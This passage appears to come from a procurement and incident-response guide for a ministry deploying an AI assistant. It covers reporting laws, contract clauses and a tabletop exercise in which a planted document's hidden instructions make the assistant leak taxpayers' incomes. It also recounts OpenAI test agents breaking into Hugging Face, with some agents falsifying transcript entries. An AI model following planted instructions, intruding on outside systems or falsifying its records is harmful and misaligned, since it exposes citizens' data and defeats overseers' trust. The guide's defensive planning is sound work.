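With an assembled system or a disconnected package, staff can do all this before the patch goes live. On a hosted service, they can do it only for a new model, while the old one is still available. Filters and server software usually change without a preview, so the ministry has to rely on its scheduled tests to catch problems with those changes. If it runs the tests every night, it will learn of a bad Tuesday afternoon update on Wednesday morning, possibly weeks before a pensioner complains.

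## Responding to an incident when several parties hold the controls

A nightly test finds only the faults its questions cover. The ministry will hear about other faults from a clerk, a citizen or a journalist, and will then have to work with several companies that each control part of the system. Many organisations have well-tested plans for ordinary cyberattacks, but few have updated them for AI, as Hengesbaugh (2026) notes in *Thought for the week*.

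The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) because it thinks traditional plans don't fit systems that act on their own. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes how to extend an existing plan instead of writing a new one. The most detailed official text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents, though they say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

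A ministry should be careful with the definitions in the American document, which is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If a planted document tricks the ministry's assistant into leaking records, that isn't a control incident, because the agencies count the planted text as an instruction. The ministry would do better to classify incidents by the harm to citizens, since nobody will know the cause on the first day.

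### Eight steps and whose help each one needs

For a hosted package, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | The buyer alone | With the vendor | With the seller's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Complaints, gateway alarms, its own tests | Patterns across other customers | Warnings from its security agencies |
| Decide who leads | Names its own lead | Vendor names a counterpart | Usually nothing |
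| Contain | Blocks requests; cuts access to its own databases | Stops features inside the service | Usually nothing |
| Preserve evidence | Copies its own logs | Vendor keeps its server and filter records | Legal help if the vendor refuses |
| Find the cause | Checks documents, permissions and instructions | Explains what the filter and model did | Intelligence about a foreign attacker |
| Repair | Changes permissions, instructions and its own filters | Changes the vendor's filter or model | Approval, if the fix is in a restricted product |
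| Notify | Tells citizens and its own regulator | Vendor tells other customers | Passes on what the vendor reported, if it chooses |
| Restore | Reopens the gateway | Ends any suspension the vendor imposed | Ends any suspension it ordered |

With a disconnected on-site package, the ministry handles more of the response itself, but the vendor still has to explain and repair its own software. With an assembled system, the contractor fills the vendor's role for most steps, and a different maker fills it for each part.

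To help detect incidents, the American agencies recommend giving affected outsiders a channel for reporting them. For the ministry, that means one telephone number and one address that the help desks at all 40 agencies and the vendor's security staff know.

Unless the parties have decided who leads the response, the suppliers may spend the first day blaming each other. CoSAI describes how the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits. Official guidance doesn't yet settle who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

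The ministry should lead the response because it has a contract with, or authority over, everyone else involved, and it knows which letters went to whom. The vendor can run the technical work on its own servers and report to the ministry's lead. The lead and a deputy both need the power to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting first, because incidents happen at weekends. The full version of the Japanese framework includes a confirmation procedure for an organisation's chief AI officer, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's contents list, and a ministry could make that officer the lead.

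Containment is easier if staff have already worked out what they can switch off. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during incidents, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance that shows what staff can isolate without breaking everything else, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the ministry, cutting the assistant off from one database stops only the requests that need that database. Blocking one average agency stops about 2,500 requests per working day, and blocking all 40 stops 100,000.

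Containment can also destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and a contractor who reinstalls the application may overwrite the settings that caused the trouble. If no more data is getting out, staff should copy the evidence before restarting. SANS, an American organisation that trains security staff, asks in a checklist whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. The ministry could prove it for its gateway log, because it sends the log's fingerprints to the audit office each evening, but it has to trust the vendor about the vendor's own records.

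The American agencies want an organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before it restores service. For the ministry, that means repeating the original incident, and several reworded versions of it, on a test copy before reopening the gateway.

The seller's government has little to do in most incidents, but it can delay a repair. If the fix exists only in a model that the government has restricted, the vendor can't supply it.

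### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia moved to ban it (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). They were the first two countries to block Grok, according to *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision* (Hürriyet Daily News).

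Grok is a hosted service, and neither government had any control over the model or its filter. A government in that position can still block traffic between its population and the service. This works on most users, but not on those who route their connection through another country.

Reuters' *Indonesia lets Elon Musk’s Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia let Grok return after three weeks. X Corp had sent the communications minister a letter listing measures that included stronger technical safeguards, according to BABL AI's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*. The company also told the ministry that it had restricted access to certain features. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring digital services, told Indonesia's state news agency, Antara, that the letter was "a basis for evaluation,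 not the end of supervision".

By blocking Grok, Indonesia obtained a written promise and some changes, but X still decided how the filter worked. The ministry could check from outside what images Grok would produce, and it warned that it might block the service again if the violations returned, according to CADE's *Grok back online in Indonesia*. The block may not have been the only reason for the changes, because regulators in Britain and the European Union were pursuing X over the same images that month.

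A ministry with a hosted assistant can stop its own traffic in the same way, but it has less leverage. When Indonesia blocked X, the platform lost access to a country of about 280 million people, and the government lost no service of its own. If the hypothetical ministry blocks its assistant to make the vendor change a filter, 40 agencies go back to writing letters by hand, while the vendor loses a small part of its traffic and perhaps none of its fee.

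### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models. Two companies held the evidence, but for a week after the last attack neither knew that both were looking at the same incident.

Hugging Face handled the first steps without outside help. Its own monitoring detected the attack, and its staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that AI models helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company also brought in outside specialists and told law enforcement, but it didn't know who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used.

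The analysis nearly stalled when Hugging Face sent its records to hosted commercial models, whose filters blocked the work because a record of an attack looks much like an attack. Any buyer of a hosted package could face the same problem. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to test such a model and have it ready before an incident. A ministry could do this with one server, even if it buys everything else from a vendor.

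*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk by OpenAI, how the company discovered that it was responsible for the attack. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found during an investigation of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

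If a vendor's test can reach a stranger's servers, it can presumably reach a customer's too. The SANS checklist covers whether an organisation's plan specifies whom to call in that case, what records to request, and what the organisation owes its own customers. Most ministries have probably planned for the vendor to help them respond to an attack, but not for the possibility that the vendor is its source.

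The main outside reconstruction is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, supplied all the records, and could remove non-public information from the report.

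The records consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other, and a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196, which it had found with a simpler and broader search.

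To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. A ministry can check any records a vendor hands over in the same way, by picking 100 letters at random from its own files and counting how many appear in the vendor's records.

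Other problems with the transcripts took more work. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified some entries, although the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. They made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free.

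METR's investigation left some questions unanswered. METR couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate and whether its repair plan would work. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but METR did not set out to confirm this. METR also admits that it made some judgement calls with the concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the terms makes the report more useful, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's permission.

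METR published on 26 August, 44 days after the last attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into root causes, including which training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records together would not have been enough for a complete account. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had named a piece of third-party software that Hugging Face's account did not, and argued that every organisation involved needed to publish details.

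A foreign ministry would struggle to get what METR got from OpenAI, which still controlled the scope despite heavy public pressure. A ministry with a standard contract and a single incorrect letter to report might receive only a one-paragraph reply from the support desk.

### A fake model, and nobody in charge

In April 2026 OpenAI published a model, Privacy Filter, for anyone to download. Somebody then put a fake version on Hugging Face. When a user loaded it, a hidden program stole passwords and browser sessions from their machine. The fake was available for about 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer linked it to another account's six uploads, which imitated other popular models.

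A ministry that removes identity numbers from letters at its gateway could easily have been interested in a model with that name. If its contractor had downloaded the fake, nobody outside the ministry would have been responsible for responding. Hugging Face disabled the page soon after the disclosure, but it couldn't clean a machine that had already loaded the file. OpenAI hadn't made the fake that carried its name and had no control over it, and HiddenLayer could only publish what it knew.

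Everything else fell to the people who had downloaded the file. They had to hear about the problem, work out whether they had the real version or the fake, rebuild their machines and change every password the program might have copied. A contractor might prefer to do this quietly. The contract makes the contractor responsible to the ministry, but the ministry can enforce that only if it finds out about the incident.

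An inference server that loads only approved files would have rejected the fake, but programmers often try new models on test machines first. The ministry's response plan should cover those machines too.

### Who receives the official reports

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates two things that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The new AI laws mostly require the formal notice:

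| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
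| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The authority in the member state where the incident happened |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

For a ministry, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, though New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. California's definition covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It does not cover a leak of tax records. New York's law also concerns critical safety incidents involving frontier models, so it would probably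 not cover the leak either.

The European definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of tax records could qualify. But providers' duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it depends on rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. A ministry in the EU that used a high-risk system would also have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

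Suppose the ministry is in Kenya and its California vendor has a reportable incident. The vendor reports it to the state's emergency office. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so a Kenyan official can't request a copy. The office may pass the information to other American authorities, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the details. The official could learn from the summary that incidents had happened, but probably not that one involved the ministry's own assistant. The EU's rules for high-risk systems wouldn't help either, because they require reports to go to the member state where the incident happened.

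Voluntary channels may do better. CISA (2025) has a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, and international partners can take part. The October practices from the three American agencies include coordination with affected parties and public disclosure. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force, because a company can ignore voluntary practices when disclosure would embarrass it most.

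Older privacy law may be more useful to the ministry than any of the AI laws. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours to tell its own regulator. Many countries outside Europe have similar laws. The vendor's notice goes directly to the buyer, but it is required only when personal data is involved. If the vendor discovers that its filter has been failing for a month but finds no leak, it has to tell the ministry only if the contract requires it.

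### A tabletop exercise: the leaked tax records

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute one about AI. The ministry could run the following exercise once for each of the three bids before choosing a supplier.

A dishonest tax adviser sends the tax agency an objection to a client's bill. The document contains hidden instructions for the agency's AI assistant to look up other taxpayers and add their details to its reply. A clerk asks the assistant for a summary and a draft answer, reads only the first page of the draft and approves it. The letter goes out with the incomes of 60 other taxpayers in an annex. Three weeks later, a shop owner phones the agency because somebody has sent her an email that states her exact income for last year and demands money.

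The clock starts with her call. All the times below are illustrative and count working time from that moment. The on-site package is disconnected.

| Step completed | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident lead hears of the call | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| The assistant loses access to the tax register | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Evidence is safe | 1 day, when the vendor confirms | 6 hours | 6 hours |
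| The ministry knows the full extent of the leak | 1 day | 6 days (**stall: missing log**) | 1 day |
| The ministry knows the cause | 7 days (**stall: vendor queue**) | 8 days | 9 days (**stall: no staff able to diagnose the model**) |
| The repair passes its tests | 10 days | 13 days | 11 days |
| Full service returns | 11 days | 14 days | 12 days |

In every version, staff find the letter on the first day by searching the agency's outgoing mail for the shop owner's name. They then have to find out whether other documents had the same effect on the assistant. In the hosted and assembled versions, the application recorded which files the assistant opened for each request. Staff search these records for requests that opened many taxpayers' files and find two more planted documents within hours.

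Nobody had switched on that record in the on-site package, so staff have to use a tool that reveals hidden text to check all 4,500 documents the agency received in the period. At two minutes each, this takes 150 hours, or five days for four people. During those five days, the victims of the other two documents don't know that a blackmailer may have their details.

In the hosted version, the response stalls later. The ministry has the planted documents but can't see why the vendor's filter let them through. The vendor's support desk rates the case medium priority because the service is running normally, and an engineer answers after six days. The ministry might have cut the wait to one day if it had had the right to set the priority itself.

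The contractor for the assembled system has all the records and full access to the model, but it cannot find the fault on its own. It rewrites the standing instructions so that the assistant ignores the planted document, but a slightly reworded document gets through. A second attempt fails the same way. After a week, the contractor hires an outside specialist, who finds that the guard model never receives text from attachments. The fault was in how the contractor had joined the parts, so neither the model's developer nor the guard model's maker would have found it.

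If the tax agency is an average one and leaves its assistant off until full service returns, the assistant would miss 27,500 requests with the hosted package, 30,000 with the assembled system and 35,000 with the on-site package. But the agency can restart the assistant earlier for requests that don't need the tax register. If those make up four-fifths of all requests and the assistant restarts for them after two days, the losses fall to 9,500, 10,000 and 11,000 respectively. The gap between the fastest arrangement and the slowest shrinks from 7,500 requests to 1,500.

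Restarting early carries some risk because a planted document could still distort a summary, so clerks would have to read the original letter alongside the draft. But the assistant couldn't leak a stranger's income, since it couldn't look one up.

The agency could go further and change the register so that the assistant can access only the file of the taxpayer whose case the clerk has open. The agency runs the register in all three arrangements, so it needs no supplier's permission. The model may still follow planted text, but it could expose very little taxpayer data. If a database programmer can make and test the change in a week, full service could return before the vendor or the specialist has finished explaining the failure.

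In all three timelines, the ministry still does not know the cause after three days. If its country has a 72-hour rule for data breaches, the first notice has to describe what leaked and leave the explanation for later. The shop owner and the other 59 people in the letter should hear on the first day, so that the warning about blackmail reaches them before any of them pays a blackmailer.

The person running the exercise can use cards to add complications. For example, a hosted model might refuse to examine the planted document, as happened to Hugging Face, or the vendor's named contact might have left the company. SANS suggests practising with two serious incidents in the same week, which would test whether the ministry has more than one capable engineer. The incident lead should stay out of the room for at least one round to test whether the deputy has the necessary access, such as the gateway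 password.

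## Choosing an arrangement and writing the contract

Running the tax-records exercise on all three bids shows the ministry where each would probably stall. The ministry still has to choose one, and the published arguments about AI exports conflict.

### The case for a service the vendor runs

The Institute for Progress made a strong case for hosted packages in its advice to the US Commerce Department. It argues that hardware deals can take years to produce anything useful, while a cloud company can often serve a new customer from machines it already runs and add capacity as demand grows. As a cautionary example, it cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced for Kenya in May 2024. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because commercial demand was too low.

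Packages also suit buyers who don't know the market. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, cites White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said that foreign governments often struggle to navigate the American industry's many products, while Chinese companies sell turnkey packages that are easy to understand.

IFP argues that an American operator improves security because it can identify its customers, record roughly how they use the machines, and revoke access. These controls mainly protect the United States, which wants to keep advanced chips away from China. The ministry also benefits because the vendor patches the system and can see attacks on other customers.

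But an operator that can revoke a smuggler's access can also revoke the ministry's, as foreign users of Fable 5 found in June. Dependence is also an aim of some proposals for exporting American AI. IFP lists "stickiness" among the advantages of cloud exports and says that subscriptions tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht writes that "America needs to export lasting path dependency on the US stack". He notes that the United Arab Emirates agreed by contract not to switch to Chinese products, but warns that such terms could drive other buyers away.

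Leicht points out that a country that buys its own chips instead still depends on others, because chips need replacing every few years and are useless without models. The ministry probably can't avoid dependence, but it can find out how long it would take to leave a supplier and make sure that the assistant keeps working in the meantime.

### The case for parts the ministry can replace

*The End of the Foundation Model Era (2026)* argues that governments need open-weight models because no vendor can withdraw them. A government can also train them further on secret data without an outside connection or having to work around a vendor's usage policy. The paper considers a closed model a supply-chain risk in itself if nobody can independently audit it. *Sovereign-by-Design (2026)* applies similar reasoning to every component, arguing that proprietary interfaces and parts the buyer can't audit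 make a system harder to observe, move or replace.

Airbnb shows that such models can handle the ministry's volume. Chinese models help the company with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and the ministry expects about 100,000 requests per working day. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing. But it has far more software engineers than most ministries, which have to find or hire someone to operate every control that a package vendor would run for them.

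A second objection is that the parts may be hard to remove. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to a warning reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

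The evidence from the companies suggests that replacing a model takes less time. The foreword itself says that replacing a model and its derivatives "can take months of work". DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a reason to reassure Congress, and a ministry with 40 agencies would be slower. Even so, the gap between DoorDash's two estimates probably comes from how deeply each model is built into other software, which a buyer can control.

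The report makes a stronger case that the models are hard to trace. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would name the models behind a product. The ministry can ask for one now by requiring each bidder to name the base model of every model in its bid, including guard models.

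The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models creates dependence and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The ministry would keep the models it had already downloaded but might not get the next one. The House report says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An older model may summarise pensioners' letters well enough for years, but a cybersecurity agency relying on one would fall behind sooner.

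### Designs that mix the two

Some countries already combine suppliers. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* describes K2 Think, an open-weight model from a university in Abu Dhabi. The university built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, trained and tested it on hardware from the American company Cerebras, and deployed it through data centres that G42 operates. The Emirates also have a large American package, so the country uses both approaches.

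A ministry can also combine integrated and modular parts on a smaller scale. The cheapest change is to put its own gateway in front of a hosted model. This gives the ministry a log, an extra filter and an off switch, but no control over the vendor's model or filter.

If the ministry keeps a second model ready, no single supplier can stop the assistant. The second model should come from a different maker in a different country and run on a different cloud, or one order might stop both. It also needs its own filter thresholds and standing instructions, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. If the ministry sent it 2 percent of ordinary traffic, or 2,000 requests per working day, staff would quickly notice when it stopped working.

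Confidential computing stops the cloud company's administrators from reading the letters, though they can still switch the machine off. Before any letter arrives, the chip produces a signed statement of the software it has loaded. The ministry's key server releases the decryption key only if the statement matches a list of approved software. IFP recommends the technique partly because the American company keeps control of provisioning, scaling and monitoring capacity. The vendor's staff also can't read suspicious exchanges, so the ministry has to do more of its own misuse monitoring.

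IFP also proposes a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", hardware and software that a buyer could use to test American models on its own premises, including for jailbreaks and compliance with local law. Confidential computing would let the buyer run a closed model without being able to copy the weights, and could help confirm that the tested version is the one the vendor will deploy. The buyer could use the kit to learn how a model behaves, but not to change anything. Testing with the kit could also miss faults in a hosted filter that isn't part of it, so the buyer would have to test the live service as well.

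A local company can operate a foreign package, as Proximus does in Luxembourg. The administrator passwords are then held by people within reach of the buyer country's courts, but the foreign vendor still writes the updates. The buyer should check which company operates the system, because it may not be the local company named on the building. At the Stargate site in the Emirates, G42 builds the computing cluster, but OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

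### Scoring the bids

The European Commission has a published method for comparing suppliers, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework. IAPP's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* reports that the Commission introduced it in October 2025 for a purchase of cloud services and released more documents after questions about how it had applied the framework.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets out eight objectives, including legal exposure, operations, supply chain and security. A bid gets a level for each objective, from SEAL-0 (exclusive foreign control) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control), and its overall level is the lowest of these. Under the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), the buyer rejects bids that miss the minimum level on any objective, then compares the rest using a separate weighted score. This score draws on 48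 criteria, according to a Commission explainer (2026).

The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum for its own purchase. At that level, if the foreign technology supplier cuts off access, the service continues but no longer gets updates or security patches. A ministry outside the EU could use the same levels, substituting its own country for the EU.

According to the guidance, its method has two limits. No supplier can realistically reach SEAL-4 at present, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The method also relies on bidders' descriptions of themselves, which take a lot of work to check.

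For an AI buyer, the larger gap is in the controls. The AI criteria cover where developers build, train and host the models, and whether the customer can audit their use. The security criteria cover who oversees logs and alerts. Neither set covers who can change a content filter's threshold, who checks for a clerk copying the pension register, or how much notice the customer gets of a new model. A European model behind a filter that only its vendor can adjust could therefore score higher on AI than a Qwen model on the ministry's own server, even though the ministry would have far more control over the Qwen model.

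The ministry can fill the gap by adding a row for each control:

| Score | What the ministry can do with the control |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, and it may not learn of changes |
| 1 | Learn of changes afterwards |
| 2 | Learn of changes in time to test them |
| 3 | Refuse or reverse changes, with the supplier's help |
| 4 | Operate and change the control without the supplier |

Suppose one bid scores 4 on filtering, monitoring and logs but 0 on update authority, and another scores 3, 3, 3 and 2. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.75, but its 0 means the supplier could replace the model without telling anyone. A minimum score of 1 on every row would rule that bid out. The ministry should set such minimums before it opens the bids, because officials who already have a favourite will be tempted to adjust them.

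### The ministry's choice

The table below gives the answers for the three bids. It assumes a disconnected on-site package and a ministry gateway in all three. The staff figures are estimates in full-time posts and include the contractor's and local partner's staff but not the vendor's.

| Arrangement and control | Operator | Viewer | Changer | Governing law | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted: content filter | Vendor; ministry for its own extra filter | Ministry sees blocks, but not the vendor's rules | Vendor; ministry within its settings | Seller's country | 1.5 |
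| Hosted: misuse monitoring | Vendor for its usage policy; ministry for everything else | Each sees its own alerts | Each changes its own | Both countries | 1 |
| Hosted: logs | Vendor and ministry, each with a copy | Each sees its own copy | Each changes its own | Both countries | 0.5 |
| Hosted: update authority | Vendor | Ministry, through notices | Vendor | Seller's country | 1 |
| On-site: content filter | Ministry | Ministry, except how the vendor trained it | Ministry within its settings; vendor beyond them | Ministry's country; seller's for new versions | 1.5 |
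| On-site: misuse monitoring | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry's country | 2 |
| On-site: logs | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry, as far as the software allows | Ministry's country | 1 |
| On-site: update authority | Ministry and local partner | Ministry | Vendor decides what; ministry decides when | Both countries | 4 |
| Assembled: content filter | Contractor | Contractor and ministry | Contractor, after a ministry official approves | Ministry's country | 2 |
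| Assembled: misuse monitoring | Contractor | Contractor and ministry | Contractor and ministry | Ministry's country | 2.5 |
| Assembled: logs | Contractor; ministry for the protected copy | Contractor and ministry | Ministry | Ministry's country | 1.5 |
| Assembled: update authority | Contractor; data-centre company for the machines | Contractor and ministry | Contractor, after a ministry official approves | Ministry's country; seller's for the chips | 5 |

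The totals are 4 posts for the hosted package, 8.5 for the on-site package and 11 for the assembled system. They cover office hours with somebody on call, but not a round-the-clock desk. Small changes in the estimates wouldn't alter the order, since the on-site package and the assembled system both need somebody to look after the machines.

The best choice for this ministry is probably the hosted package behind the ministry's own gateway, with a smaller open-weight model on standby at the domestic data centre. The ministry has few engineers and a modest load. Its worst likely problems are a sudden cut-off, which the standby model helps with, and an error it can't explain, which its own log helps with. If the standby model needs two more staff posts, the total is six.

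Whether the standby is worth two posts depends on how often the main service fails. Suppose the assistant saves a clerk three minutes per request and the standby can handle four-fifths of requests. In an interruption of 12 working days, like the one in June, the standby would answer 960,000 requests and save 48,000 hours, or about 27 years of one person's work. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, it would save at least as much work as the two posts require if such an interruption happened at least once every 13 years. If the assistant saved only one minute per request, the interruption would have to happen about once every four years, and the decision would be much closer.

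Another ministry that already employs a dozen capable engineers might prefer the assembled system, since it would be paying them anyway, and an intelligence service might prefer the disconnected site. The ministry discussed here should also reconsider its choice if the vendor refuses to give notice of changes or to let it use a second supplier.

### Clauses in plain words

The ministry's lawyers will turn the following drafts into legal language. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

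> **Notice of changes.** The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it replaces or retires a model, and keeps the old version available until then. It gives ten working days' notice before it changes a filter, a threshold or its own standing instructions. In an emergency it may act first, but it must tell the ministry within 24 hours what it changed.

Vendors will object that advance notice of a filter change could help attackers. The emergency sentence covers most such cases, and the vendor can describe the kinds of request affected without revealing the rule.

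> **Log access.** The supplier returns the model version, the filter version and any filter action with every answer. It preserves any other record about the ministry's requests within four hours of being asked, and hands it over within five working days. If a court or government demands the ministry's records, the supplier tells the ministry first, unless the law forbids this.

If a vendor refuses to hand over its internal filter scores, the ministry could agree to have an independent auditor, chosen by both sides, read them at the vendor's office.

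> **Patch deadlines.** When a critical flaw becomes public, the supplier repairs its hosted service within three days and confirms the repair in writing. For machines that the ministry or its contractor runs, the supplier delivers a signed patch within three days, and the contractor installs it within seven days of the flaw becoming public. If the model gives citizens wrong information, the supplier offers a workaround within two working days.

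The last sentence requires a workaround because nobody can honestly promise that retraining will fix a model's mistake by a given date. For open-source software, the contractor can promise to install a patch but can't promise that volunteers will write one, so its contract should require it to disable the affected feature or isolate the server until a patch is available.

> **Incident lead.** The consortium's anchor member names one incident lead and a deputy, and ensures that someone answers their telephone at any hour. The lead may instruct every member. The ministry decides how urgent an incident is. The anchor member compensates the ministry for any member's failure and afterwards settles with its partners how much each owes.

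IFP warned that the consortium model leaves it unclear which company leads and how the members share risk, costs and liability. The export programme's rules don't settle this for a foreign buyer, so the contract has to. The ministry should also see the part of each membership agreement that gives the lead its authority. Without it, the ministry may not know whether the anchor member has promised something that its partners never accepted.

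> **Exit and substitution.** The ministry may send any share of its requests to another supplier at any time. It may run other models and applications on hardware it has bought. When the contract ends, the supplier continues the service for up to 12 months at the same price. It hands over the ministry's standing instructions, filter settings, test results and training examples in formats that other products can read. The ministry may keep using any version installed on its premises.

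The second sentence is there because IAPS found it unclear whether a consortium could let a buyer use the capacity for anything outside the original proposal. Some sellers may accept it, since Leicht suggests letting buyers run open models on American hardware after a delay. To support the last sentence, the ministry can point to the American government's own purchasing, where emerging federal standards require "irrevocable government use rights", according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*.

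The ministry should also read the standard clause that excuses a vendor from providing the service when a government forbids it. The vendor will insist on keeping that clause, but may agree not to charge for days without service, whoever caused the interruption.

### What a seller's government can override

The seller's government could interfere with each clause in a different way:

| Clause | What the seller's government could do | What the ministry would still have |
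|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Order an immediate change, possibly in secret | Its own tests and its second model |
| Log access | Obtain the vendor's copy, forbid the vendor to mention it, or block a handover | The copy from its own gateway |
| Patch deadlines | Forbid the vendor to send patches or staff | Patches it already has, and public fixes for open-source parts |
| Incident lead | Restrict what the lead may tell foreigners | Its own lead and its own switch |
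| Exit and substitution | Stop the 12 months of continued service | The second model and any files already delivered |

The ministry is therefore safer receiving material during the contract than relying on a promise to deliver it later. A vendor that has agreed to hand over the filter settings when the contract ends might be unable to do so after a government order, but the ministry would keep any files it had already received. The contract should schedule such deliveries every month. Delivery gives less protection for hardware and licensed software, because American export rules can continue to apply to them afterward.

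A buyer may face a new rule that it did nothing to provoke. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes November's rule on remote access to chips as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A foreign ministry's lawyers could hardly have predicted this when they signed a contract for data centre space.

The ministry's own government could ask the seller's government for a written assurance that public services will get a period of notice before any suspension. This would be worth having, though the seller's government could break it in an emergency, when the ministry would need it most.

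### Checks before signing

The ministry should run its checks while bidders still want the contract. If a bidder won't allow a test before signing, the contract can make the first payment depend on passing it.

1. Each bidder fills in the control table with the names of companies and job titles. The auditor then asks the holder of each account to log in and make a harmless change.
2. Staff run the staged-abuse test and the retrieval drill on a pilot with four agencies.
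3. The ministry's lead calls the consortium's incident lead at three in the morning on a Sunday.
4. The pilot agencies work for a day on the second model.
5. The pilot agencies work for a day with the foreign connection cut.

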